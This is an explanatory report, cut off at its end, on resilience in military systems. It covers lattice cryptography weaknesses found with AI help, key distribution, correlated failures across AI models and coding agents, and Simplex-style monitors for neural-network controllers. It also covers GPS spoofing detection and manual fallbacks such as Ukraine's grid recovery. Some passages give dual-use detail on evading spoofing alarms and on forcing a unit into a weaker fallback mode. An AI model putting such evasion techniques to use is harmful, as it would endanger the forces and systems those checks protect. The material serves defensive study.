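On 28 July 2026, Anthropic published an attack that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found with occasional guidance from one researcher, who was not a lattice specialist. The model discovered a hidden symmetry in HAWK's grid. According to Straznickas and Weis (2026), in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, this lets an attacker recover the key by solving a grid problem in about half as many dimensions. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports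 that the expected work for the smallest version fell from 2^64 to 2^38 steps, a factor of

2^64 / 2^38 = 2^26 ≈ 67 million.

The larger versions remained impractical to break. Doubling the key size would have restored security but removed much of HAWK's appeal. The Hacker News (2026) reported that HAWK's designers confirmed the result and then withdrew it on 29 July.

The HAWK signature scheme had survived two years of expert review before the AI found a weakness in it, which took 60 hours and about $100,000. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so withdrawing it took one announcement. If an army had built it permanently into 50,000 radios, it would have had to recall or replace them. A software update might not have been safe, because radios use signatures to check that an update is genuine, and an enemy who could forge HAWK signatures could have sent a fake one.

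A replaceable system therefore needs a second way to authenticate the change, such as a signature based on different mathematics or a technician who connects to it by cable. It must also stop accepting the old method after the change, or an attacker could make it switch back. The NSA warned in December 2026 that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later, DiMolfetta reports.

### New doubts in late 2026

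The chosen standards also rely on lattices. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum attack on some lattices with extra structure, the type that ML-KEM and ML-DSA use. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, found that breaking the actual standards this way would take far more computation than older attacks, which are already infeasible. The result still shows that security grows more slowly with size than experts had thought, and the group expects others to improve the attack.

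Two days later, the US government warned that AI companies' discoveries affected some encryption already in use. Press coverage linked the warning to the lattice papers, but Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said on 5 December that the warning concerned separate weaknesses they had found in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said these weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards or pose an immediate threat to the public. Both companies plan to move their systems to the new standards by mid-2027.

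CIRG recommends continuing the switch, because a quantum computer could break the older methods with far fewer resources. It also encourages hybrids that combine two kinds of mathematics. If the hybrid is built properly, an attacker has to break both.

Post-quantum signatures can take a long time to send over slow military radios. An ML-DSA signature at the highest security level is 4,627 bytes long, compared with 96 bytes for an elliptic-curve signature of the kind the US military has used. At 2,400 bits a second, the ML-DSA signature takes about 15 seconds to send and the elliptic-curve signature about a third of a second. Two units that already share a secret key can authenticate a message with a 16-byte code instead.

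### Keys delivered by hand

The simplest fallback is to generate random keys at a secure site and have couriers deliver them. The units then encrypt with AES, whose security does not depend on factoring, elliptic curves or lattices. The four European authorities recommend such pre-shared keys, alone or with post-quantum cryptography, where they can be distributed securely. The NCSC warns that pre-shared keys are hard to manage in large systems.

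If every pair among n units has its own key, the number of keys is

n(n − 1)/2.

If every pair of units shares its own key, a network of 100 units needs 4,950 keys. Each unit stores only 99 keys of 32 bytes, which takes little memory, but the force has to track who holds which key, replace them all on time and destroy the old ones. Giving all 100 units the same key avoids most of this work, but if the enemy captures one radio, the other 99 units need a new key before they can trust the network again.

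| Arrangement | Keys for 100 units | After the enemy captures one radio |
|---|---|---|
| One key per pair | 4,950 | The other 99 units stop using their 99 keys with it |
| One key for everyone | 1 | The other 99 units all need a new key |

Delivering the keys takes the most time. If each of 100 units needs a four-hour visit from two couriers every month, the visits take 9,600 staff hours a year, the work of about five or six full-time staff. Couriers may not be able to reach a unit that is surrounded or at sea. Delivering several months of keys in advance helps, but it also gives the enemy more keys to capture.

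Radios can limit the damage from capture by calculating a new key from the old one each day, using a function that nobody can practically reverse, and then erasing the old key. Someone who captures a radio on Friday can then read traffic from Friday onwards, but not traffic recorded on Thursday or earlier.

Couriers can also carry one-time pads. A 64-gigabyte memory card holds enough random data to protect almost seven years of continuous speech at 2,400 bits a second, but only about 28 hours of video at 5 million bits a second. Both sides must destroy each part of the pad after using it, because a pad used twice can reveal both messages.

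The people who handle the keys are the main weak point. John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, began selling key material to the Soviet Union in the late 1960s, and his spy ring operated until 1985. Having two people handle every key makes such theft harder but doubles the staff needed. A force without enough staff to do this for every unit could reserve hand-delivered keys for the few links it must keep if public-key cryptography fails.

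## Redundancy, failure detection and switching to a simpler mode

A second encryption method, like a second sensor or data centre, helps only if it survives whatever disables the first. A common-cause failure occurs when one event disables several supposedly separate backups. Even with a good backup, someone has to notice that the main system has failed and switch over, and an enemy may try to trigger that switch.

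### Why a third backup may add little

Suppose a system fails on 10% of missions. If a force carries three of them and their failures are unrelated, all three fail together on

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of missions.

Now suppose that a fifth of each system's failures come from something that hits all three at once, such as the loss of a shared generator. If p is the failure rate and β the shared fraction, the chance that all three fail is about

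βp + ((1 − β)p)³ = 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.08³ = 2.05%.

That is about 20 times the first figure.

| Systems carried | Share of failures with a common cause | All fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Three | None | 0.1% |
| Two | A fifth | 2.64% |
| Three | A fifth | 2.05% |
| Five | A fifth | 2.00% |
| Three | A twentieth | 0.59% |

Going from three systems to five makes almost no difference because shared causes of failure disable the extra two as well. Removing most of the shared causes cuts the joint failure rate by more than two-thirds. An enemy will also look for these shared causes. If the enemy has a 30% chance of finding and destroying the shared generator, the joint failure rate is at least 30%, regardless of the peacetime rate.

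A force can't easily confirm by testing that redundant systems rarely fail together. To show with 95% confidence that three systems all fail together on no more than 0.1% of missions, it would need about 3,000 missions without a joint failure. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, at the much higher reliability aircraft software needs, no experiment can establish that separately written programs fail independently.

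### Separately written programs that fail together

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the classic experiment on whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two US universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification, without discussing the work. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile.

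In a million tests, 23 of the 27 programs were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed on the same test 1,255 times, compared with about 126 expected if failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. About half the faults involved more than one program. For example, some students checked whether three points lay on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero, and forgot that the angle could also be 180 degrees.

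Knight and Leveson concluded that using several versions of a program may be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts, not that it is useless. They also warned that the result might not extend to other programs.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of students. The researchers combined agents and models from several companies with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the entry test. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected. Many made the same geometrical mistake. To find the smallest circle around three points, they drew the circle that passes through all three, which is often too big. Changing the agent or the language did not eliminate the shared failures.

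Letting three programs vote cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of this benefit came from outvoting one bad program, which accounted for more than half of all the failures. Without it, single programs would have averaged about 173 failures. The worst trios still failed 419 times because at least two of their members were wrong on the same tests.

### Language models from different companies

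Models from different companies can make the same mistakes, so buying from several companies does not guarantee independent opinions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses among the wrong answers. Models from the same company had more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

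Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts such correlations into a number of independent votes. If φ is the average correlation between two models' errors, n models are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)φ)

independent ones. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, and φ was 0.39, so the nine were worth 2.2 votes. At that correlation, no number of extra models could raise the total above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The "right" answer was the majority view of 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of the 51 may be defensible readings.

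Mathematics avoids most of that ambiguity. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models from 21 providers all failed the same 17 of 330 problems (5.2%), more than twice the share predicted from correlations between pairs of models. Voting cannot produce the right answer when every model is wrong. But 17 is a small number, and errors in the answer key would also appear as problems that every model failed.

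Voting can even be less accurate than using the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Models also tend to make errors together in forecasting, which is closer to military planning. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three companies' models, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

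A lower correlation may not prevent many shared errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. If each accepts a fraction p of false claims and their errors have correlation ρ, it becomes

both accept = p² + ρp(1 − p).

| Each model's error rate | Correlation | Both accept a false claim |
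|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| 15% | 0.36 | 6.8% |

The error rates are invented, but the team measured the correlations, using classifiers that read the models' internal activity. They were 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them. In the team's data, mixing families lowered the rate of shared errors only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with a second type of classifier, mixing raised the rate slightly. A buyer may therefore gain more from a more accurate second model than from one made by a different company.

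Having eight AI suppliers protects the Pentagon better against a contract dispute than against a mistake the models share. At Kohli's correlation, eight models are equivalent to about two independent votes. Comparing their answers is still useful, because disagreement shows that at least one is wrong. In the table's first row, comparison with a second model would expose about half of the first model's errors. But agreement is weak reassurance, because unanimous verdicts in Kohli's test were right only 91% of the time. Eight models reading the outdated label on the Minab school would probably all have repeated it, and a recent photograph would have been more useful than a ninth model.

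### Different physics, power, networks and suppliers

Copying a learned component also copies its design faults, so *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) favours backups that use a different algorithm or a different kind of sensor. A planner can look for shared causes of failure by asking what both systems depend on.

| Kind of diversity | Backup that looks separate | What both still need | More independent backup |
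|---|---|---|---|
| Physical principle | GPS receiver from another maker | The same satellite signals | Inertial navigation |
| Power | Second computer in the same tent | One generator | Computer with its own battery |
| Network | Second internet company | One cable trench | Radio link |
| Supplier | Second brand of radio | The same chip or software library | Radio with a different chip and software |

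The backup in each row removes only one kind of shared cause of failure. An inertial system doesn't need satellites, but it may share the GPS receiver's battery and display.

Nuclear engineers use similar checks. The US nuclear regulator's *Common Cause Component Modeling and Treatment of Cross-Unit Common-Cause Failures* lists operating conditions, environment, design and maintenance as links between components. It notes that components from different manufacturers can share a design. In 1998, the packing that seals backup cooling pumps failed at one plant on both the pumps driven by electric motors and those driven by turbines. Such cases seem to be rare, since the regulator found none that affected the hydraulic parts of differently driven pumps between 2006 and 2020. Diversity therefore seems to work most of the time, though each additional type of equipment needs its own spares and training.

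### A four-tier communications plan

US forces plan their communications in four tiers: primary, alternate, contingency and emergency, or PACE. A unit uses the primary route until it fails, then moves down the list. CISA's *Leveraging the PACE Plan into the Emergency Communications Ecosystem* (2023), a US government guide, warns that each step down usually means more work for users. If a phone call replaces an email, for example, the recipient may have to write the message down and type it in again.

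Bradley and Almanza, both officers in the US Army's III Armored Corps, describe a 2024 exercise in California in *PACE on Paper, Silence on the Gun Line*. One network component failed at the corps headquarters, which then had no voice link, data link or backup to its division for four days. Bradley and Almanza warn that treating all four tiers as parts of one network removes the redundancy.

Their article includes the corps's plan for sending artillery data:

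- **Primary:** the Army's tactical internet.
- **Alternate:** radios that use military satellites or pass messages between nearby radios.
- **Contingency:** high-frequency radio, which can reach over the horizon without satellites.
- **Emergency:** software on vehicle computers that can use a satellite, the tactical internet or a commercial connection.

Most of the routes appear to connect computers running AFATDS, the Army's fire-control software. The table shows how four events would probably affect each tier, based on the components in the plan.

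| Event | Primary | Alternate | Contingency | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters network equipment fails | Stops | Works | Works | Works by satellite |
| Enemy jams the satellites | May stop | Short range only | Works | Needs an internet connection |
| AFATDS fails | Stops | Voice only | Voice only | May work |
| Enemy spoofs the observer's GPS | Wrong target position | Wrong target position | Wrong target position | Wrong target position |

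The plan copes fairly well with jamming because high-frequency radio needs no satellites. It provides much less protection against failed fire-control software and none against a false position, because all four routes would transmit it unchanged. Bradley and Almanza also note that the alternate route fails if the divisions haven't received the right radio, and that the emergency route needs a software upgrade. AFCEA's *Lessons From the 12-Day War* stresses that alternate routes must be in place, tested and ready before the first strike.

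Some units may stop trying backup communication links one at a time. Breaking Defense (2026) describes a network that splits and encrypts data and sends it over several routes at once. This removes the delay of switching, but all the routes then depend on the software that divides the data. More transmissions can also help an enemy locate the unit.

### Checking a new position against the predicted one

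To detect spoofing, navigation software predicts where the vehicle should be, using its last position and its inertial sensors, and compares each new GPS fix with the prediction. If the expected error σ is the same in both directions, the test value is

d² = (east–west gap² + north–south gap²) / σ².

When nothing is wrong and the errors follow a bell curve, d² follows a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom and exceeds 9.21 for only 1% of fixes. If σ is 10 metres, an alarm set at 9.21 goes off when the gap exceeds about 30 metres.

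At one fix a second, a 1% false alarm rate means 36 false alarms an hour. A crew would soon ignore them.

| False alarms per fix | Gap that sets off the alarm | False alarms at one fix a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 m | 36 an hour |
| 0.1% | 37 m | 3.6 an hour |
| 1 in 360,000 | 51 m | One every 100 hours |

Raising the limit by 21 metres would nearly solve the problem if errors followed a bell curve. Signals that bounce off buildings and hillsides cause large errors more often than that, so the last row is optimistic.

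A patient spoofer can stay below any of these limits. Suppose the software moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new fix. The enemy starts from the true position and shifts the false signal by half a metre every second. The estimate follows, and the gap settles at

0.5 / 0.1 = 5 metres.

After ten minutes, the vehicle's estimated position is off by about 300 metres, although the typical gap stayed well below 30 metres. The only clue is that alarms at the 1% setting rise from 36 an hour to about 58.

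Averaging helps reveal a steady shift in the signal because random errors cancel out. Over 100 fixes, the random error of the average falls to about one metre, so a constant five-metre gap stands out in less than two minutes. The enemy can respond by shifting the signal ten times more slowly. The gap is then only half a metre, which an ordinary sensor bias could also produce, but after an hour the position is off by 180 metres.

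A separate inertial system that GPS never corrects wouldn't reveal this either, because its own error typically grows about ten times as fast. A backup can expose a false signal only if the signal drifts faster than the backup does. To detect a slower one, the crew needs an occasional fix from something that doesn't drift, such as a known landmark.

Software can detect some language model errors by checking whether a model's answers contradict each other. Gorbett and colleagues asked models to judge pairs of opposite statements. A model that accepts both "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72" must be wrong about one, and software can detect this without doing any arithmetic. After the team corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, the check exposed between 30% and 78% of the errors that two models shared in their written answers. The check cannot catch a model that consistently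 accepts the wrong statement and rejects the right one.

### Handing control to a simpler controller

Run-time assurance automates both the check and the switch. The usual design is called Simplex, and *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) traces it to a method for trying out new controllers on dangerous equipment. It has three parts: a complex controller that performs well but that nobody can prove safe, a simple controller that engineers can verify, and a monitor that chooses between them. In a drone, it works like this:

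1. The complex controller, perhaps a neural network, proposes the next movement.
2. The monitor calculates where that movement could take the drone.
3. If the simple controller could still keep the drone safe from every one of those positions, the movement goes ahead.
4. If not, the monitor gives control to the simple controller, which might stop the drone or turn it back.
5. The complex controller gets control back only after the drone has been well inside the safe limits for some time and the proposed movements pass the check again.

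The monitor has to act before the drone reaches the limit. Suppose the drone must not cross a border, flies at no more than 20 metres a second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. Stopping takes 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres. A half-second delay in switching adds 10 metres and a possible position error adds 30, so the switch must happen at least 80 metres from the border. If the complex controller also took over again at 80 metres, the two controllers might keep swapping control. A sensible rule could be to return control to the complex controller only after the drone has been at least 120 metres from the border for ten seconds.

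The simple controller doesn't have to complete the mission. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) emphasises that the two controllers need not do the same job, so one can be simple enough to verify. But the monitor needs trustworthy information. If it uses the same GPS receiver as the complex controller, a 300-metre spoofing error will take the drone across the border while the monitor still places it on the safe side.

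Fighter aircraft already use a similar method. In 2014, the US Air Force began fitting F-16s with a system that predicts collisions with the ground. If the pilot doesn't react in time, it rolls the wings level, pulls the aircraft up and then returns control. The Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots. Here the complex controller is a person, so the system's record supports the method but doesn't show how well it would work with a neural network.

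Tests with learned controllers are at an earlier stage. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* describes two implementations and notes that engineers must design the switching rule separately for each system. The 2026 paper on foundation models describes NeuroSymLand, a drone-landing system that turns a neural network's view of the ground into symbols with probabilities. Software then assesses safety before the drone acts on a landing decision.

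The problem is harder with several vehicles, because two drones could collide even if each makes a manoeuvre that is safe on its own. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) describes a version of Simplex for groups, in which engineers must show that each vehicle's decisions and the interactions between vehicles are safe.

### Why targeting and planning are harder to limit

The F-16 system works partly because the limit is clear. The ground is on a map, and hitting it is always bad. "Do not strike civilians" is just as clear to a person, but a monitor can't measure it directly. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), which deals with AI agents that change cloud computing systems, similarly distinguishes formal limits, which run-time checks can enforce, from judgments about what an action means, which remain probabilistic.

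Targeting software can still enforce some formal limits. For example, it could block any target whose record has expired or that lies within 500 metres of a listed hospital. These rules check only the records, so a rule against striking schools would not have protected the school in Minab, which was listed as military.

The simple mode for targeting is usually to hold fire and ask a person. This suits a planned strike on a building but not air defence. A missile travelling at 250 metres a second covers the last 10 kilometres in 40 seconds, so waiting for an answer may be more dangerous than firing without one. Air-defence crews therefore need to agree on rules beforehand, such as firing automatically only at objects above a certain speed that are heading for the base.

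Flaws in plans are even harder to detect. Software can check that each unit has enough fuel and that no two units will use the same bridge at the same time. But a plan that passes every check may still fail because it assumes the enemy will stay where it is, which no monitor can verify in advance.

### When the enemy triggers the fallback

A simpler mode is often easier to attack than the main one, so an enemy may want to force the switch, for example by adding noise to a quantum link. Suppose an attack succeeds 5% of the time against a force's main system and 30% of the time against its fallback, and the enemy can trigger the switch in 80% of attempts. The overall chance of success is

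0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 5% = 25%.

Once an enemy can cause the switch, the force's security depends largely on the fallback. Halving the main system's weakness, from 5% to 2.5%, lowers the total weakness only to 24.5%, while halving the fallback's, from 30% to 15%, lowers it to 13%.

Switching rules can show an attacker how to force a unit into a slower mode. Modern War Institute's *PACE Communications Card* (2025), which accompanies a story about a fictional division, gives unusually detailed rules. A unit leaves its primary route after missing two of the checks held every 15 minutes, or after losing more than half its data for ten minutes. It then moves to an alternate satellite route, which carries no free text. Two failed identity checks send the unit straight to the emergency tier of long-range radio, couriers and paper. This protects the unit from an impostor's orders, but an impostor could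 also fail the check twice on purpose to slow the unit down.

Another rule on the card switches a unit to its alternate communications route after a GPS spoofing alarm. This may help if the alarm indicates wider jamming. If only the position is false, the unit loses capacity and sends the same wrong coordinates more slowly. Switching rules work better when each one specifies a fault and replaces only the faulty part, which here is the source of the position.

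A force can also make the switch harder to trigger by requiring two alarms out of three, from sensors that work on different principles. If an enemy can keep one alarm on permanently, a false alarm from either of the others triggers the switch. If each of those has a 1% chance of a false alarm at each check, with one check a second, this happens about every 50 seconds. Requiring each alarm to persist for three checks in a row reduces this to about once every six days, but delays the switch by two seconds. Real errors tend to last longer than a second, so the improvement would be smaller.

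The card requires proof of identity at every tier, down to a stamp or signature on paper orders. A stamp is easier to forge than an encrypted code, so a commander could restrict what the weaker tiers may do. For instance, a paper order might authorise artillery fire only at targets that the unit had already approved. Someone who forged an order could then waste ammunition but not choose a new target.

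If a drone's simple controller always lands when the monitor detects an obstacle, an enemy can bring the drone down with a convincing fake one. Giving the controller a choice of safe responses, such as climbing, turning back or continuing at a different height, makes the fake less useful to the enemy. Reducing unnecessary switches to the simple controller also helps. *Synergistic Simplex* describes designs that do this by having the simple controller pass information to the complex one. The link between the two then needs protection, because a fault that crosses it could disable both.

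Returning to the main system is also risky. If the unit switches back automatically as soon as the alarms stop, an enemy can turn a jammer on and off to keep it changing modes. If an officer must approve the return, a short attack can leave the unit in the weaker mode for hours. One compromise is to restart the main system in the background, compare its results with the fallback's for a fixed period, and return only if they agree. Staff should also record the time and reason for each switch, as the card requires. If attacks repeatedly follow within minutes of a switch, the enemy is probably causing the switches.

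## Low-technology equipment and procedures as a fallback

A low-technology fallback, such as a paper chart, field telephone or hand-operated switch, does a task with little or no software, networking or satellite signal. Because these fallbacks have so little in common with digital systems, they can survive an event that disables both a system and its digital backups. Ukrainian engineers used hand controls to restore power after a cyberattack, and a US warship sailed from Hawaii to California without electronic navigation. But these methods handle far less work than the systems they replace, and a poorly designed manual mode contributed to a collision that killed ten US sailors.

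### Five design rules

| Rule | Reason | How a fallback might break it |
|---|---|---|
| Share nothing with the main system | One event could disable both | Staff plan to print paper maps after the network fails |
| Handle only the essential task | Every extra function adds parts, training and weak points | A backup radio has to carry video |
| Suit the people who will be there | The expert may be wounded or on another ship | Only the navigator can use the sextant |
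| Stay in working order | Nobody notices a dead battery in equipment they never use | The paper charts are ten years old |
| Get regular use | People hesitate to rely on a method they have never seen work | Staff have only read the procedure |

A backup can do less than the main system and still be useful. A 100-character report of an enemy position contains about 800 bits, which a radio sending 2,400 bits a second transmits in a third of a second. The same radio would need about 35 hours to send one minute of video at 5 million bits a second. A unit that requires its backup to carry video will probably buy another satellite link, which the enemy can jam along with the first.

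### Danzig's case for doing less

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, wanted the government to apply similar thinking to the main systems themselves. In *Surviving on a Diet of Poisoned Fruit* (2014), he argued that the features that make digital systems useful also make them insecure. According to his summary, reproduced in Just Security's *New Cybersecurity Primer by the Center for a New American Security*, networks help people work together but also let intruders in. Storing data in one place makes it quicker to use but easier to steal in bulk. Complex software can do more, but it has more flaws and makes intruders harder to detect. Letting users change data directly saves time but removes the human approvals that a slower process required.

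He therefore wanted the United States to give up some of these benefits in its most important systems. He proposed four methods:

- Remove functions, so that the system does less and has fewer flaws.
- Add people and other non-digital safeguards.
- Use several different digital systems for the same job.
- Invest in systems that lose performance gradually instead of stopping.

In a targeting system, for example, the first method might be a terminal that displays target lists but can't open email. The second might be an officer reading the coordinates back over a field telephone before a strike. An intruder who changed the coordinates on one screen would then also have to fool the two people comparing them aloud.

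Danzig called this a strategy of "abnegation", meaning self-denial. According to FCW's *Former Navy secretary calls for minimalist approach to IT security* (2014), he wanted critical systems to have digital capabilities "no more extensive than required to perform their core mission". His example of excess was the office printer, which may also fax, scan and communicate with other devices without its owner's knowledge. In later slides, Danzig (2015) suggested that the government build a Navy ship with fewer digital vulnerabilities and use it to work out general principles.

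Danzig proposed a minimum standard for deciding what to protect: digital weaknesses should never leave the United States unwilling to make, or unable to carry out, a decision fundamental to its security. This helps identify the systems that matter most, but it doesn't settle how much to remove from each. The loss is also visible every day, while the benefit appears only in an attack. Danzig noted that users commonly buy less security than they could because of the cost and inconvenience.

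Removing functions can make a system harder to defend. A radio that can't receive remote updates gives attackers one less way in, but a technician has to visit it to fix a flaw. If each visit takes half an hour, fixing one flaw in 50,000 radios takes 25,000 hours of work. AI makes this worse by finding flaws quickly. A simpler radio should need fewer fixes, so whether to remove the update function depends on how much other code the designers can remove with it.

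The security specialist Dan Geer makes a related argument about whole networks in an essay for the Hoover Institution. He compares a failure spreading between services to a forest fire. Firefighters clear a strip of land so that the fire has nothing to burn there, and Geer wants similar gaps in the most critical infrastructure, using analog equipment that is not connected to anything else.

### Idaho's consequence-driven method

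Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, developed a procedure for deciding where such gaps and manual controls should go. It is called consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Tier 1 Engagement Expectations* (2021), it aims for engineering solutions, "not just cyber controls", and the laboratory applies it with the US Departments of Energy, Homeland Security and Defense. Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel (2020), in *CCE Phase 1*, describe four phases. At an air base that depends on an automated fuel depot, they might work like this:

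1. **Choose the worst events.** The team decides what the base can't tolerate, such as losing half its flights for more than a day. It lists events that could cause this, drops any that a cyberattack could not produce, and scores the rest.
2. **Map the dependencies.** The team traces everything the fuel pumps rely on, including their controller, the technicians' laptop and the company that supplies the software. It looks for places where one part trusts another without checking.
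3. **Plan the attack.** The team works out what an enemy would need to know and reach, such as the controller's model and the pressure at which a pipe bursts.
4. **Remove the physical effect.** Engineers might fit a mechanical relief valve that opens at a safe pressure whatever the software does, and a hand pump for emergencies. If they can't remove the effect, they watch for anyone collecting the information identified in phase 3.

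The method assumes that the attacker already has every password, physical access, expert knowledge and the right tools. A better firewall therefore can't lower an event's score, which pushes the team towards physical changes. Freeman and colleagues also tell teams to consider automated processes that people can't perform fast enough by hand, and equipment that many sites share, because one attack may work on all of it.

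Teams score each event 0, 1, 3 or 5 on several criteria. The scores below are invented.

| Criterion | Pumps stop until staff restart them | Software overfills a tank and starts a fire |
|---|---|---|
| Area affected | 5 | 3 |
| Duration | 1 | 5 |
| Number of devices affected | 1 | 1 |
| Danger to people | 0 | 5 |
| Doubt about the repaired system | 1 | 3 |
| Cost | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 9 | 22 |

The fire scores much higher, even though stopping the pumps is probably easier for an attacker. The first phase deliberately ignores likelihood for the most part. This makes sense against a capable enemy, who will choose an attack because it does a lot of damage. It makes less sense for a force that can afford only a few changes, since it may spend the money on an event that no enemy could realistically cause. The scores are also judgments, and a team that added another safety criterion would widen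 the gap.

The method is most useful where physics sets a clear limit, such as the pressure at which a pipe bursts. Targeting has few such limits, so it usually needs a human check instead of a mechanical safeguard such as a relief valve.

### Restoring Ukraine's power by hand

The best evidence that manual equipment can defeat part of a cyberattack comes from Ukraine. On 23 December 2015, attackers opened circuit breakers at more than 50 substations belonging to three power companies, cutting off about 225,000 customers. At two of the companies, operators watched the attackers move the cursor across their screens and switch off the power, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022). The attackers probably first got in through fake emails, as early as May 2014.

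The attackers also tried to prevent recovery. They overwrote the software in devices that connected the control rooms to the breakers, erased parts of other computers, and scheduled backup power supplies to switch off. A flood of fake calls blocked one company's call centre for three hours.

After the cyberattack on Ukraine's power grid, engineers drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within six hours. Behr and Sobczak (2016), in *Utilities Look Back To The Future For Hands-On Cyberdefense*, credit manual controls left over from Soviet times. Lee and Conway, who helped investigate the attack, emphasise the crews in *Ten Years After Ukraine's Power Grid Cyberattack*, because they already knew how to work by hand after lightning strikes and equipment failures. The controls and the skill were both necessary, so the case can't show which mattered more.

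The fallback restored the essential service but not normal operations. Two months later, the companies were still operating substations by hand, and Lee and Conway say the companies went without automation for almost a year. They consider it a misunderstanding to treat the six-hour recovery as a defensive success. Still, a customer without heating in December would have been far better off waiting six hours than several weeks.

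The attack's small scale also helped. SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) rates the effect on the national power system as low. If 25 crews each needed two hours per substation, including the drive, they could restore 50 substations in four hours, but 500 would take 40 hours.

Attackers can expand their operations more easily than defenders can add repair crews. Lee and Conway report that the 2015 attack took 20 people and 45 minutes, while malware that the same groups built for a second attack in 2016 could do the work in 45 seconds. Lee runs a company that sells protection against such attacks, so he has an interest in stressing the danger, but the general point is sound because copying software costs almost nothing, while a second repair crew costs as much as the first.

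Automation has also reduced the number of people available to do the work by hand. Andy Bochman of the Idaho laboratory told The CyberWire that it can replace 100 people who run a process manually with a handful who supervise it. The US targeting cell that shrank from 2,000 people to 20 would have the same shortage if it had to return to manual work. A force that wants a manual fallback therefore has to plan for enough staff as well as manual switches.

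### Physical throttles after the McCain collision

Manual modes can also cause accidents. On 21 August 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain entered the Singapore Strait, one of the world's busiest waterways. At 5:19 a.m., the captain saw that the helmsman was struggling to steer and control the engines at once, according to Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision*. The captain ordered a second sailor to take over the throttles at a neighbouring station.

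While using a touchscreen to transfer the throttles to another station, a sailor on the US Navy destroyer *John S McCain* accidentally transferred the steering too. The helmsman thought the steering had failed, but it still worked from the other station. The two throttles were also set differently, which helped turn the ship into the path of the tanker *Alnic MC*. The ships collided at 5:24 a.m., killing ten sailors and injuring 48. NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* puts the damage to the destroyer at over $100 million, while the Navy's safety command estimates over $223 million.

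The US National Transportation Safety Board mainly blamed poor oversight, which had led to weak training and procedures. But its *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019) also explains that the crew was steering in "backup manual mode", which removed a safeguard against transferring the steering by accident. The board recommended that destroyers with this system use computer-assisted steering except in an emergency.

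Navy crews overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls when surveyed. USNI News' *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (2019) reported that the Navy planned to fit physical throttles to every destroyer of this class that had touchscreen ones, starting in summer 2020. According to a report quoted by Task & Purpose, a lever gives immediate feedback by touch and makes it easier to tell whether both propellers are turning at the same speed.

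The Navy chose throttle levers because they are easier to use, but they may add little protection against a cyberattack. They required software changes as well as new hardware, so they apparently still work through the ship's control system and would not be an independent backup if that system were hacked.

The collision also shows that the advice to use a fallback often needs qualifying. The McCain's crew used theirs in heavy traffic, where a mistake left only minutes to recover. Crews should practise where they have room to correct mistakes, and designers should keep as many safeguards in the manual mode as they can.

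### Celestial navigation returns

Celestial navigation finds a ship's position from the angles of the sun, moon, planets and stars above the horizon. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching it in 2006 and resumed in summer 2015, partly because of cyber threats to electronic navigation. According to *Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015), the restored teaching took up three hours of a longer navigation course. Ocean Navigator pointed out that this left out most of a celestial navigator's work. Three hours can cover how the method works but is hardly enough to prepare students to use it as a fallback.

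A much better test took place in February 2022, when the amphibious assault ship USS Essex sailed more than 1,800 nautical miles from Hawaii to California. The bridge crew used no navigation equipment that needed electricity. O'Donnell and Chlaupek, who led the navigation, report in *Ships Must Practice Celestial Navigation* (2025) that the ship was five nautical miles off its planned track on the first day and stayed within two for the rest of the voyage. The U.S. Navy's *Stars Guide Essex Home* gives an average deviation of two nautical miles. Officers elsewhere on the ship monitored its GPS position and would have intervened if it had strayed ten miles off track, but they never had to.

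The voyage required a lot of work. Both navigators spent about 18 hours a day on or near the bridge, and the calculations alone took three to four hours. The crew usually had no fix for 12 hours at night, and cloud twice extended the gap beyond 15 hours. During such a gap, a small steering error grows:

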